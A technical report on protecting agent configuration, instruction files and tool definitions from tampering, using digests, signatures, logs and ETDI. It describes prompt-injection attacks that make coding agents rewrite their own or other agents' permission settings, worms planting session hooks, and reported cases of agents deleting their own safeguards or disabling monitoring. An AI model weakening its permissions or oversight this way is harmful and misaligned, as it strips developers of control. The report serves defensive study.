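# Tamper-evident provenance for code and prompts that AI agents can modify

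## How an agent comes to run what it has changed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a shell or a file editor. The harness is the code, prompts, tools, memory handling and settings around the model that make it an agent. Most of a harness consists of ordinary files, and an agent that can edit files can often edit these too. Some products rely on this to let the agent save notes on what it learned, which are loaded at the start of the next session. But a change made this way can also take effect in a later session that has greater permissions, without anyone having noticed or approved it.

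Provenance is a record of where an item came from, who or what changed it, when, and from which earlier version. It is tamper-evident if a later check can detect an alteration, even if nothing stopped it at the time. Software distributors have long used the underlying tools to protect programs from outsiders. Agents are harder to protect because the agent itself often has a good reason to write to the files that need protecting.

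### What an agent can edit, and when the harness reads it back

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, use "self-state" for the stored files that an agent later reads to decide how to act. A file counts, whatever its name, if changing it can alter the agent's tool use, memory or later decisions. They sort these files into instructions (persona, assumptions about the user, rules, guidance on tools), memory, and configuration, which includes the schedule of recurring actions. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) uses a broader category, the harness, which is all the source code that runs the agent, including the system prompt and tool definitions.

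An edit to one of these parts has no effect until the harness reads that part again, and the timing differs from part to part. Most rows of the table below use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the example. Anthropic describes instruction files and memory in *How Claude remembers your project*, settings in its settings documentation, and skills in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Tool definitions usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for how agents discover and call tools offered by servers.

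| Part | What it holds | When it comes back into use |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | The loop that calls the model and runs its tools | When the program next starts |
| System prompt | Standing text that precedes the user's request | From the start of a session |
| Instruction files | Project rules and conventions | In full at launch; files in subdirectories once the agent reads something there |
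| Memory | The agent's own notes from earlier sessions | At the start of every session, up to the first 200 lines or 25KB |
| Settings | Permissions, choice of model, scripts that run on set events | Mostly at once, because the harness watches the files; a few keys at the next start |
| Skills | Installable folders of instructions, often with scripts | Name and description at startup, the body when the model judges it relevant, bundled files on demand |
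| Tool definitions | Each tool's name, description and input format | When the harness asks the server for its list |

Claude Code enforces settings whatever the model decides, whereas instruction files and memory only enter the model's context, and the model may fail to follow them. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave several harnesses the same file of rules and counted how often the agent obeyed. When the file had the name Claude Code looks for, the agent followed eight of nine rules in all four runs. When the same content was in a file named AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignores, the agent followed four of those eight in at most one of the four runs. Zhang and colleagues also point out that content can change while the path stays the same, so a log that records only paths does not identify what the agent read.

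Tool definitions may also sit on someone else's machine. The Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one when the list changes, but the protocol's caching rules may let a client reuse an old list for a stated time. An agent can also change its own tools without touching a definition, by editing the configuration that names the servers.

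A list of these places made by hand will probably miss some. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) wrote a program that traces data from file reads to the model's context, and ran it on three open-source agent frameworks. It found 31 persistent places that the agent could write to and whose content later reached the model.

### A worked example: one word in a settings file

A company runs an agent on a shared server, and a developer works with it in a project folder during the day. The agent may edit any file in the folder, and its credentials give it access only to a test database. One of the files, `settings.json`, contains the line `"shell": "ask"`, which makes the harness hold each shell command until a person approves it. The agent changes `ask` to `allow` at 15:00 on Tuesday.

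At 02:00 on Wednesday, a scheduler starts the same harness in the same folder to clean up the production database. This run has production credentials, and nobody is at the keyboard. On earlier nights, a shell command outside the routine failed because nobody could approve it, but tonight such a command runs.

The company and the setting are invented, but Claude Code has had a very similar setting. According to Anthropic, a permission mode named `bypassPermissions` took effect from any settings file until version 2.1.257. Newer versions ignore it in a project's files and accept it from the user's own settings, settings an organisation manages, or the command line. Anthropic explains in its guide to scripted use that an unattended run, like the nightly job in the example, loads the same context as an interactive one. It also runs the project's hooks (scripts that fire on set events) without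 showing a trust dialog, even in a folder nobody has marked as trusted. For scripts, Anthropic recommends the `--bare` option, which skips hooks, skills, tool servers, memory and instruction files. The list of what it skips doesn't include permission values, the kind of setting in the example.

The run that matters happens eleven hours after the write. By then the developer may have closed the session, and a colleague who saw the edit at 15:00 saw only one harmless-looking word in a test environment. The agent that wrote the word could not open the production database, but it only needed permission to edit one file, because the nightly job had the other permissions. Here, "elevated permissions" means rights beyond those in force when a change was written, such as running commands without asking or using production credentials. Under live reloading, the daytime session would be able to run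 commands without asking within moments, and the night run would have both permissions.

Zha and Wang write this order of events as a formula:

$$W(f, t_w) \prec R(f, t_r) \prec A(t_a)$$

The danger can be seen as a sequence in which a tainted write *W* to a file *f* is followed by a read *R* of that file by something with authority, and then by a high-risk action *A*. On this view, an agent's ability to write to a file does not by itself make the file dangerous. A control that checks only the write at 15:00 cannot determine what will read the file at 02:00. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, adds that such a change persists after the agent that made it is gone and reaches every agent that shares the file.

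### Three ways the word could have changed

An attacker may cause the change through prompt injection, in which the agent treats text it reads as an instruction, although the text has no authority to instruct it. Suppose a bug report contains a line that directs agents to set `shell` to `allow`. The report's author needs no account on the server; in Zha and Wang's threat model, the attacker can only place text where the agent will process it. The agent makes the edit with its own legitimate rights. Chen and colleagues compare this to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority.

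An agent may also make such changes without an attacker, because it is trying too hard to finish its task. For example, if the harness keeps stopping the developer's tests to ask for approval, the agent may remove the approval step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat it as a failure of authorisation, distinct from prompt injection, and include rewriting configuration the user never mentioned. They wrote 500 harmless tasks that could all be completed within scope, and ran four agent products on them about 7,500 times. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in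 0.2 to 4.5%.

On paired tasks in those tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope, but did so in 17.1% of cases when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark with scenarios built to elicit overstepping, reports it in 19.51% of runs. Both benchmarks show that agents can exceed their brief without hostile text, but they count every kind of overstep, including deleting files and snooping on credentials, so neither gives a rate at which agents loosen their own settings.

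The third route is authorised by developers, who now build loops in which a system rewrites its own harness to perform better. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the loop into four stages, in which the system diagnoses recurring failures in its logs, proposes edits, validates them on test tasks, and deploys those that pass. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a careful version that makes only small edits to declared parts of the harness, records and tests those edits, and can reverse them. Anthropic has said it hopes agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

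Such a loop could easily arrive at `allow`. If nightly runs were failing on unapproved commands, it could propose the edit, and the success rate would rise. Shah and Kathrotia state the goal as a constrained optimisation, which maximises the expected success rate over possible harnesses subject to a limit on token cost and a gate. To pass the gate, the modified code must run and results on held-out tasks must not get worse. Neither constraint covers permissions, so unless someone adds one that does, an edit that succeeds because it widens the agent's rights counts as an improvement.

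In all three cases the same account writes the same word to the same file. Chen and colleagues use π(*x*) for all the information a given check receives about an operation *x*. They state that if an attacker's write *a* and a legitimate update ℓ satisfy π(*a*) = π(ℓ), the check must give both the same answer. Their claim covers only checks that use just the current operation's account, file, type and metadata. A system can distinguish the cases by adding context, for instance by accepting settings changes only through a trusted broker or during a declared update phase.

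### Digest, signature, attestation and log

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and any change to the file gives a different result. Suppose the approved `settings.json` has digest D1 and the version with `allow` has digest D2. If the nightly job gets D1 from a trusted source, it can detect the change by computing the current file's digest and comparing the two. The comparison doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters, since even a stray space produces a new digest. It is also useless if the agent could overwrite the stored D1 with D2, because the changed file would then match.

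A digest also covers only the data someone chose to include. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, observes that an agent's credentials ordinarily stay valid after its tools change, and proposes certificates that carry a digest of the agent's whole tool configuration. The agent gets access only if its current digest matches the certified one. The check takes about 97 microseconds in the basic version. Zhou deliberately leaves memories and preferences out of the digest because they change constantly, so the check would not detect a poisoned note in the agent's memory.

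A digital signature ties a digest to a key. The holder of a private key signs D1, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the key was used to sign exactly these bytes. A valid signature doesn't show that the approver read the file correctly or even opened it, so if the company's lead engineer signs D2 in a hurry, the changed file still verifies. Old signatures also remain valid. Suppose the engineer once signed a version with `allow` for an isolated test machine. An agent can restore that version without new approval, because a plain signature doesn't limit where or until when the file may run.

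An attestation is a signed statement about an item, such as who built it or which tests it passed. For the example, it might read: "The file with digest D2 passed the project's tests on Tuesday at 16:10." A verifier can confirm which key signed the statement and which file it concerns. The statement can still be false, or true but irrelevant, as it is here because the tests ran against the test database and never touched production. In hardware, the word refers more narrowly to a processor's signed report of the code it has loaded. Zhou argues that this check is not enough either, since an agent can pass it and then acquire new tools unnoticed.

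Programs can add entries to an append-only log but cannot change or remove old ones unnoticed, typically because each entry includes the digest of the one before. The company's log could show that the agent's account replaced D1 with D2 at 15:00 and that the nightly job loaded D2 at 02:00. People tend to forget to record the load, and without that entry an investigator knows what was on disk but has to guess what the job ran. The log shows the order of the recorded events but cannot show that every event was recorded, and it cannot help anyone stop the job from loading D2 unless someone reads it before 02:00.

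### Five separate aims

Safeguards against such changes pursue different aims, and success at one says little about the others.

The system can keep the change from taking effect by refusing the write at 15:00 or by refusing to load an unapproved file at 02:00. Refusing every write also blocks the developer's legitimate updates.

Detecting the change means learning that the file is now D2. Attributing it means finding out who or what made it. A computer's own records can show the account and the process, but in all three stories above these point to the agent. To tell the stories apart, an investigator also needs to know what the agent had read and what someone had asked it to do.

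Judging a change means deciding whether it is acceptable. Chen and colleagues warn that an alert about a modified file does not by itself establish an attack. For `allow`, the decision depends on facts outside the file, chiefly that a job with production credentials loads it. Even very small changes can be attacks. Chen and colleagues' catalogue of attacks includes edits of four bytes or fewer, such as a changed digit or a toggled true-or-false value. Reading the source code is not always enough to judge a change, as Ken Thompson showed in 1984 with a compiler that inserted a back door its source code did not contain.

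Undoing the change means restoring D1, which is easy if a protected copy exists and someone knows that D1 was the last good version. A recent backup may already contain the bad edit, and an older one may lack a week of legitimate work. Restoring the file also does not recover the database rows that the night run deleted.

### Where the checker and the keys must sit

None of this works if the agent can write to whatever checks it. If the list of trusted public keys sits in the project folder, the agent can add its own key. Likewise, the agent can disable a script that watches for settings changes if it can edit the file that switches the script on. Chen and colleagues therefore run monitors, backups and policy enforcement under an operating-system account separate from the agent's, with storage the agent cannot write to. Shah and Kathrotia call for keeping a self-improvement loop's grading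 scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, since otherwise the optimiser can pass its tests by altering the grader or inventing the logs. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code's settings is the managed file, whose values user and project settings cannot override.

The private key also needs to be out of the agent's reach, and hiding the key file is not enough. If the company's signing service signs whatever the agent submits, the agent can get D2 signed without reading the key, and the signature will verify at 02:00.

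## Reported cases of changed agent settings and instructions

In 2025, security researchers found a close real counterpart in GitHub Copilot to the invented company's change from `ask` to `allow`. Later reports describe agents that edited each other's settings, worms that spread through configuration files, and an agent that loosened its own rules with no attacker involved. Case reports can show that such changes happen and by which route, but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong and unnoticed changes go unreported. Several of the reports come from companies with a commercial interest. Forever Security, which found the Downloads case below, sells monitoring for agents, and Sonar and Pillar promote their own products in their accounts of the worms.

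### Copilot switches off its own approvals

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant whose agent mode runs inside the editor VS Code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that the agent could create and change files in the open project without asking, and that it wrote the changes straight to disk. One file it could change, `.vscode/settings.json`, accepted an option that turned off every confirmation, including those for shell commands. The option was experimental but worked in the ordinary release of VS Code.

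For the demonstration, Rehberger placed an instruction in a source file and had Copilot work on that file. Copilot added the option to the settings, immediately stopped asking for approval, and ran a command that opened the calculator. An attacker could have run anything the developer's account could run. Copilot needed a person's approval to run shell commands, but not to make the file edit that removed this requirement. Rehberger also tried writing the instruction in invisible characters, which worked several times but unreliably.

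Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in its August updates. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk also found the flaw, so it was probably not hard to find. Microsoft rated its severity 7.8 out of 10 and recorded no known attacks, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*, lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 and fixed in 17.14.12.

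When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger pointed to other files that Copilot could write with an effect similar to changing the approval option. These included the list of tool servers and `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines commands for the editor to run. Rehberger's preferred fix was to have a person approve file changes before the agent makes them. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin also thought people still had to watch what the model does. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to test attacks on Copilot's chat extension, but could still reliably trick the model.

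### One agent edits another's settings

After some of these disclosures, vendors began preventing agents from overwriting their own settings without the user's permission. Rehberger then showed a way around this protection in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. Many developers use two or more agents on the same code, for example to have one review the other's work. Copilot could still write to the files that control Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In the demonstration, hostile text causes Copilot to add a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. When the developer next starts Claude Code, it loads the new entry and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings.

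Microsoft did not consider the report severe enough for an immediate fix, though Rehberger notes that its team might look into better protections. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that sensibly designed agents had by then locked down their own settings, but that running several agents in one environment made those settings vulnerable again.

Six months later, David Kaplan of the security company Origin independently found that the same technique still worked, and learned of Rehberger's post only after writing up the results. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Linux. Each agent generally refused a direct request to weaken its own settings. Codex also ran in a sandbox (a restricted environment) that made its configuration directory read-only. Kaplan first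 put two instructions in one file, one for each agent to weaken the other, and the agents recognised the plan and refused. Because Claude Code read `CLAUDE.md` and Codex read `AGENTS.md`, Kaplan could then give each agent only the instruction meant for it, and each rewrote the other's settings.

The edits would have let Claude Code run any shell command without asking and given Codex full access to the machine without requiring approval. Claude Code's newer restriction on `bypassPermissions` in project files covers only part of these changes, because the test file also contained a rule allowing every shell command and a line turning off the sandbox.

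Both defences failed because they protected only the agent's own configuration. The models handled the other product's configuration as an ordinary project file, and the sandbox also allowed writes to it. If each of *n* agents protects only its own files, it can still write to the files of the other *n* − 1, which leaves *n*(*n* − 1) routes, or twenty for five agents. A vendor can close the routes that start at its own agent only if it knows where every other product keeps its settings. Rehberger suggests a simpler rule, that agents should ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot. This would cover most settings, but not `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`.

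The owner of the machine is in a better position, since both Codex and Claude Code can take their settings from a managed file. Kaplan cautions that neither product sets strict values in that file by default, and that an administrator has to lock down each agent separately.

Even complete rules on what agents may edit don't cover other programs running under the same account. NVIDIA demonstrated this with a malicious library. When the library detected that it was running under Codex, it wrote an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to Go programs and not to mention the delay in summaries or pull requests. The library wrote the file itself, so limits on Codex's editing tool would not have applied.

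### Worms that spread through configuration files

In May 2026 attackers began to use this route on a large scale. On 19 May, someone with a stolen maintainer account published malicious versions of about 323 packages on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. In *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, published by the code-analysis company Sonar, Carlsen-Phelan calls it the first real attack of this type designed to persist through agent sessions. Earlier npm attacks ran their code once, during installation. This worm also added a hook to the project's Claude Code settings that reran the malware at the start of every session, and it added a similar task for VS Code. It then searched the disk for other projects and did the same there. The hook ran with the developer's full rights and without showing a prompt, and removing the package would have left the hook in place.

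A related worm, Miasma, also spread without any package. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a commit (a recorded set of changes) of 3 June 2026, whose message said that it updated dependencies. It updated none. It added one large malicious script and five ways to start it:

| Program | File changed | What starts the script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.json` | A hook, when a session starts |
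| Gemini CLI | `.gemini/settings.json` | A hook, when a session starts |
| Cursor | `.cursor/rules/setup.mdc` | A written rule that tells the agent to run it |
| VS Code | `.vscode/tasks.json` | A task, when someone opens the folder |
| npm | `package.json` | The project's test command |

SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* explains that Cursor gets a written rule because it has no shell hook, so the attack there depends on the model following the rule. In the other four cases, the attack runs without any decision by a model. The repository was safe to download but not to open in any of these programs.

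The same commit reached five repositories of one maintainer within 49 seconds. SafeDep used GitHub's code search to find 123 repositories that contained both the Claude Code hook and the Gemini CLI hook. This count is a minimum because the search indexes only default branches. It covers planted files, and nobody has published how many developers opened one.

The commits were poor evidence of who had made them. Those in the maintainer's repositories were unsigned and bore the name of GitHub's automation service, which anyone can enter as the author. In a Microsoft repository, the attacker used a real contributor's stolen access token and backdated the commit to 2020. SafeDep could not determine how the attacker first got in. A later variant, Hades, had a staging repository with commits under the name `claude`. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) shows that this doesn't implicate Claude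 Code. By default, Claude Code leaves the developer as author and only adds itself as co-author, so someone had set the name deliberately.

StepSecurity discovered Hades in Python packages on 8 June 2026. In Fogel's reconstruction, the malware steals a developer's GitHub token, lists every repository the token can write to, and commits poisoned agent settings to each. The cycle repeats when another developer opens one of those repositories in an agent, so taking down the original package does not stop it. Drawing on StepSecurity's analysis, Fogel adds that inside GitHub's build system the malware can publish packages with provenance statements that appear to come from the organisation's official pipeline. A check that verifies only which pipeline built a package would accept them.

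Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* lists the response to the worm as disabled repositories and quarantined packages. No vendor could fix the problem with a patch. The article reports 73 disabled repositories. Fogel gives the same number for the Microsoft repositories the worm reached, so it may reflect the scale of the response better than that of the infection.

Some existing controls might have helped. VS Code does not run such tasks automatically in folders the user hasn't trusted, but developers tend to trust a colleague's repository by reflex, and automated build systems often turn off the trust prompt. Mindgard reports in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that approving a folder in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI also covers all later changes to its files. Claude Code's approval prompts don't apply to start-up hooks, though administrators can restrict the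 tool to hooks they have vetted.

Tenable, another security company, found that the malware added its hook to the existing ones and left those working, so the developer would not notice a fault. In text-based rules files, it included an instruction for the model not to mention the command to the user. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) advises teams to require review for changes to these files, and to compare their digests with expected values before any task that uses a language model. Comparing digests would catch an added hook that a reader might mistake for normal configuration. Tenable's plan records the expected digests when a repository is set up, so it is of little use if the files are already poisoned by then. A check in the build system also runs too late to protect a developer who has already opened the folder on a laptop.

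Tenable recommends replacing GitHub tokens immediately after installing an untrusted package. However, Fogel warns that Hades installs a monitor that deletes the user's home directory if the stolen token stops working, and advises disconnecting the machine and removing the monitor before replacing the token. This order is safer when an infection is possible.

Other attackers use the same kind of file. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json` in a Cursor folder that security engines failed to detect for several days after someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. A Mandiant analyst confirmed it was malicious, and Google's threat intelligence service linked the file to an attacker it was already tracking.

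### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

In the worm cases, the malicious files arrived with code, but in October 2026 Forever Security reported one found in an ordinary Downloads folder. The company observed much less on a customer's machine than it later produced in tests.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a coding agent that tried to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package, while working in a folder on a customer's machine. Forever's software blocked the installation before any code ran. The agent was following an `AGENTS.md` file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and nobody knew how the file had got there. The case shows that someone wrote such a file for real use and that an agent began to obey it, but not that an attack was completed or that a website delivered the file.

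For the tests, Forever built a web page that saves a file named AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page with harmless text. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default with only a notification, while Brave asked first. For the file to affect an agent, the user must still start the agent in that folder. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, Codex must also trust the folder, which it does once the user has worked there.

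Forever then gave Codex the attacker's own file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex changed its settings and ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator, and Forever ran the real package once. The file's length (13 KB) and dull tone seem to have helped the attack succeed, since Codex refused a short request to install a package.

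For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a new file with a different attack. The file contained instructions to save a settings change that sent the agent's requests to the attacker's server, which was presented as a company's internal gateway. The requests carried the user's login token, which an attacker could use to take over the account. Claude Code complied about half the time, although it normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones. Because the attacks differ, the two percentages don't measure how much safer one product is than the other.

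The Codex attack persisted through an entry in `~/.codex/config.toml`, which holds settings for the whole computer. The planted `AGENTS.md` had Codex add what looked like a server for project tools. Codex starts its configured servers whenever it launches, so every later session would run the attacker's command, even in a different project. A developer might start Codex in Downloads to sort files, and the command would run again the next day in a project with production credentials. Deleting `AGENTS.md` doesn't remove the entry. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) advises users to remove the changed settings by hand and replace their tokens.

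Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This is true of reading the file, but less convincing when text from one folder then changes settings for the whole machine. In Kaplan's tests, Codex's sandbox already made the directory holding those settings read-only, so a vendor can restrict the write. The planted file also told Codex to start a second session with approvals and the sandbox switched off, which a vendor could block when the request comes from an instruction file. VPNLab.io reports that neither company commented on the research.

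Forever estimates that about half of its customers run an agent in Downloads, though its executive summary describes that half as companies whose employees use these assistants at all. Either way, the estimate is of how many companies are exposed, and Forever reports finding only this one planted file. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), a German report, points out that Forever's post is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

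KIberblick also mentions that since September 2026 Claude Code has read `AGENTS.md` when a folder has no `CLAUDE.md`. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it ignored the file. The change slightly widens the exposure, because a planted file written for Codex may now reach Claude Code too.

### Changes without an attacker

MITRE lists changes of this kind as AML.T0081. The entry covers altered system prompts, replaced knowledge sources, changed tool settings, and disabled controls that keep a person involved. It includes only changes made by an adversary, so it leaves out agents that loosen their own settings while trying to help.

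*Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, by Roli Bosch, who runs a small company that studies the behaviour of language models, describes a case in which Claude Code changed its own settings. Bosch had forbidden it to push code (upload it to a shared repository) because Bosch wanted to review everything first. When two contributions were ready, the agent said that Bosch would have to approve the push when prompted, but no prompt appeared. Bosch asked how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now." Claude Code deleted the two rules that blocked pushing from its settings file, pushed both contributions, and then offered to restore the rules.

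Whether Bosch authorised this is debatable, even with the full conversation available. Bosch meant the whole sentence as a request for information, but its second half can easily be read as an order. Bosch had also set up the original rules by asking Claude Code to edit the same file, so the agent had reason to treat such edits as part of its job. The ambiguity would not have mattered if the harness had shown Bosch the two deletions and waited for approval.

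Nothing in the software prevented the edit. Claude Code could change the rules file with the same tool it uses for source code. Users had already reported this weakness to Anthropic in November 2025 on macOS and in January 2026 on Linux. The first user had tried several protections, including making the file read-only, and none worked. Anthropic closed the first report, and the second was still open when Bosch added this case to it. Bosch was doing routine work, unlike the earlier users, who were deliberately testing the permission system.

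More than one product has shown this behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

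## Signing and pinning tool definitions, plugins and skills

An agent's harness also uses components that other people write and keep changing. Outside providers run many tool servers, and developers install skills and plugins (packages that can bundle skills with tool servers) from public marketplaces. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. A user may approve a component once, when installing it, and then rely on it for months.

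In a rug pull, a provider gets a tool approved and then maliciously changes what it does without triggering a new request for approval. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) illustrates this with an invented tool called Daily Wallpaper. The user allows version 1.0 to use the internet and set the desktop background. Weeks later the provider, or someone who has broken into the server, adds code that searches the Documents folder for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The version number is still 1.0, so the user sees no new approval request.

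An attacker can change a tool undetected after the user approves it if the client stores only the approved name and never compares the current tool with the one the user saw. If the tool runs on a remote server, the user's own records may not show the change either. Red Hat (2026) points out that someone can change what a server returns without a commit, a review or an automated test in the user's repository.

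### Cursor remembered a name and forgot the command

In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported finding this weakness in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, named the flaw MCPoison. A Cursor project can contain a configuration file that lists tool servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the developer's computer, and optional arguments. Cursor asked for approval when an entry first appeared, but after that it identified the entry only by its name.

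The researchers' demonstration required write access to a shared repository. They committed an entry with a harmless command and waited for the victim to open the project and approve the entry. Then they kept the entry's name but replaced its command with one that gave them control of the victim's machine. Cursor silently ran the new command every time the victim opened the project.

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10. The vulnerability record, CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*, adds that an attacker who can write files on the victim's machine doesn't need access to the repository. An agent with a file editor can write those files, so hostile text that reached the agent could have led it to rewrite an approved entry.

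Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a prompt.

This fixes the vulnerability they found, but an entry only points to a program. In the demonstration, the malicious command started a separate script file. If the approved entry had named that script from the start, an attacker could have changed the script later without changing the entry, and comparing the two entries would have shown no difference.

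### How ETDI signs a tool definition

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposed extension to the Model Context Protocol. Bhatt and colleagues designed it to defend against rug pulls and against impostor tools that copy the name and description of a trusted one. They worked from the protocol's March 2025 version, in which a tool definition contained nothing a client could use to verify who wrote it or whether anyone had altered it.

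Under ETDI, the provider writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The provider can add a digest of the tool's API contract, a machine-readable description of the requests a server accepts and the responses it returns. The provider then signs the whole definition with a private key. Clients get the matching public key beforehand, for example with the application or from a trusted registry.

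When a client meets a definition for the first time, or meets an update, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key, and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the user has never approved this tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the user has approved the same version number before, it compares the digest of the definition with the stored one. If they differ, it asks again, even though the signature is valid.
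4. If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks the user to approve the new version.
5. If the version number is lower, it logs a warning. Whether to allow, warn about or block the older version is a "policy decision".
6. It stores the version, the digest and the permissions as the new approval.

The third step is the one Cursor lacked. It catches a provider who signs two different definitions and calls both version 1.0.

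The fifth step is weak because, in the published pseudocode, the client only warns about an older version and then stores it as the approved one. A server could therefore move users back to a properly signed release with a known flaw. The pseudocode is a simplified sketch, and a careful developer would block the downgrade, but the design doesn't require it.

Bhatt and colleagues are also not quite consistent about which changes need a new approval. They state as a principle that any change to a definition requires a new version, but in their security analysis they mention only changes to "security-relevant aspects", such as permissions and formats. The stricter rule is safer because the model reads the description, and a provider could insert a hostile instruction there without changing a permission or a format.

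Under the stricter rule, an agent with fifty tools that each change once a month would show its user about fifty approval prompts a month, nearly all of them for harmless updates. Bhatt and colleagues accept that the approval process needs careful design, but they didn't test one on users.

### A dishonest provider, and a server that changes behind its description

ETDI protects well against impostors. Someone who copies a trusted tool's description cannot sign it with the real provider's key, and a client can hide or block tools whose signatures it doesn't recognise.

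A dishonest provider already has a valid key, so it can add a permission to the definition and sign the new version. The client will show a prompt, and the user has to notice, for example, that a wallpaper tool has no need to read documents. The provider can avoid the prompt by leaving the definition alone and changing only the code on the server.

Call the definition *d*, its signature σ and the server's code *c*. The client computes two things:

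$$\mathrm{Verify}(d, \sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad H(d)$$

where *H* is the hash function. Neither of them depends on *c*. If the provider replaces *c* with something malicious, both results stay the same and the client has no reason to ask again. Daily Wallpaper, the example Bhatt and colleagues use to explain rug pulls, is a case of this kind, because its code changes while its stated version does not.

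Their answer is the digest of the API contract. The digest would help when an honest provider changes the interface, because the provider would have to declare the change. But the provider supplies the digest, and the contract describes only what goes in and out of the tool. For example, the operator of a remote tool that scans documents for personal data could start keeping a copy of every document without breaking the contract, because the tool would still accept a document and return a result.

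If the server runs on the user's own computer, the client can compute a digest of the program files each time it starts the server. To verify which code a remote server is running, the client would need something like hardware attestation, and somebody would still have to read the attested code.

The other defence is to limit what the tool can reach. Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine that permits or refuses each call based on the tool's identity, the action, the resource and circumstances such as the time and the user. If every file access went through the engine, Daily Wallpaper could not open the Documents folder. The document scanner still could, because it needs to read documents to work. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a component could defeat the engine by bypassing it or giving it false information about the circumstances.

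ETDI comes with example code but no measurements of how much delay the checks add, how many prompts users would see, or how the system performs under attack. Some of its security properties can still be judged from the design. One counterexample is enough to show that a design fails against a given attack, and the unchanged definition is one here. Standard cryptography also gives good reason to believe that an outsider without the key can't forge a signature. Only deployment could show how often providers lose their keys, or whether users still read the prompts after seeing dozens in a month.

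### Pins and lockfiles for plugins and skills

Plugins and skills are easier to check than remote tools because their files are installed on the user's machine. Ordinary package managers often use a lockfile, which lists every component with its exact version and a digest. The installer checks each download against the lockfile and stops if they don't match. A version number alone would give much weaker protection, since a maintainer might be able to publish different files under the same number.

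Plugin marketplaces can get a similar guarantee from Git, which identifies each commit by a 40-character hash that depends on the content of every file in that commit. A marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and pins the plugin to that commit's hash in its catalogue. The agent should then install only the reviewed files.

The security company AIR has shown why marketplaces want this. It had earlier planted a malicious skill that reached more than 26,000 agents. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* also cites research on 925 skills in use that could be hijacked through the repositories behind them, which affected 134,000 agents. AIR sells a plugin marketplace, so it has an interest in these numbers looking large.

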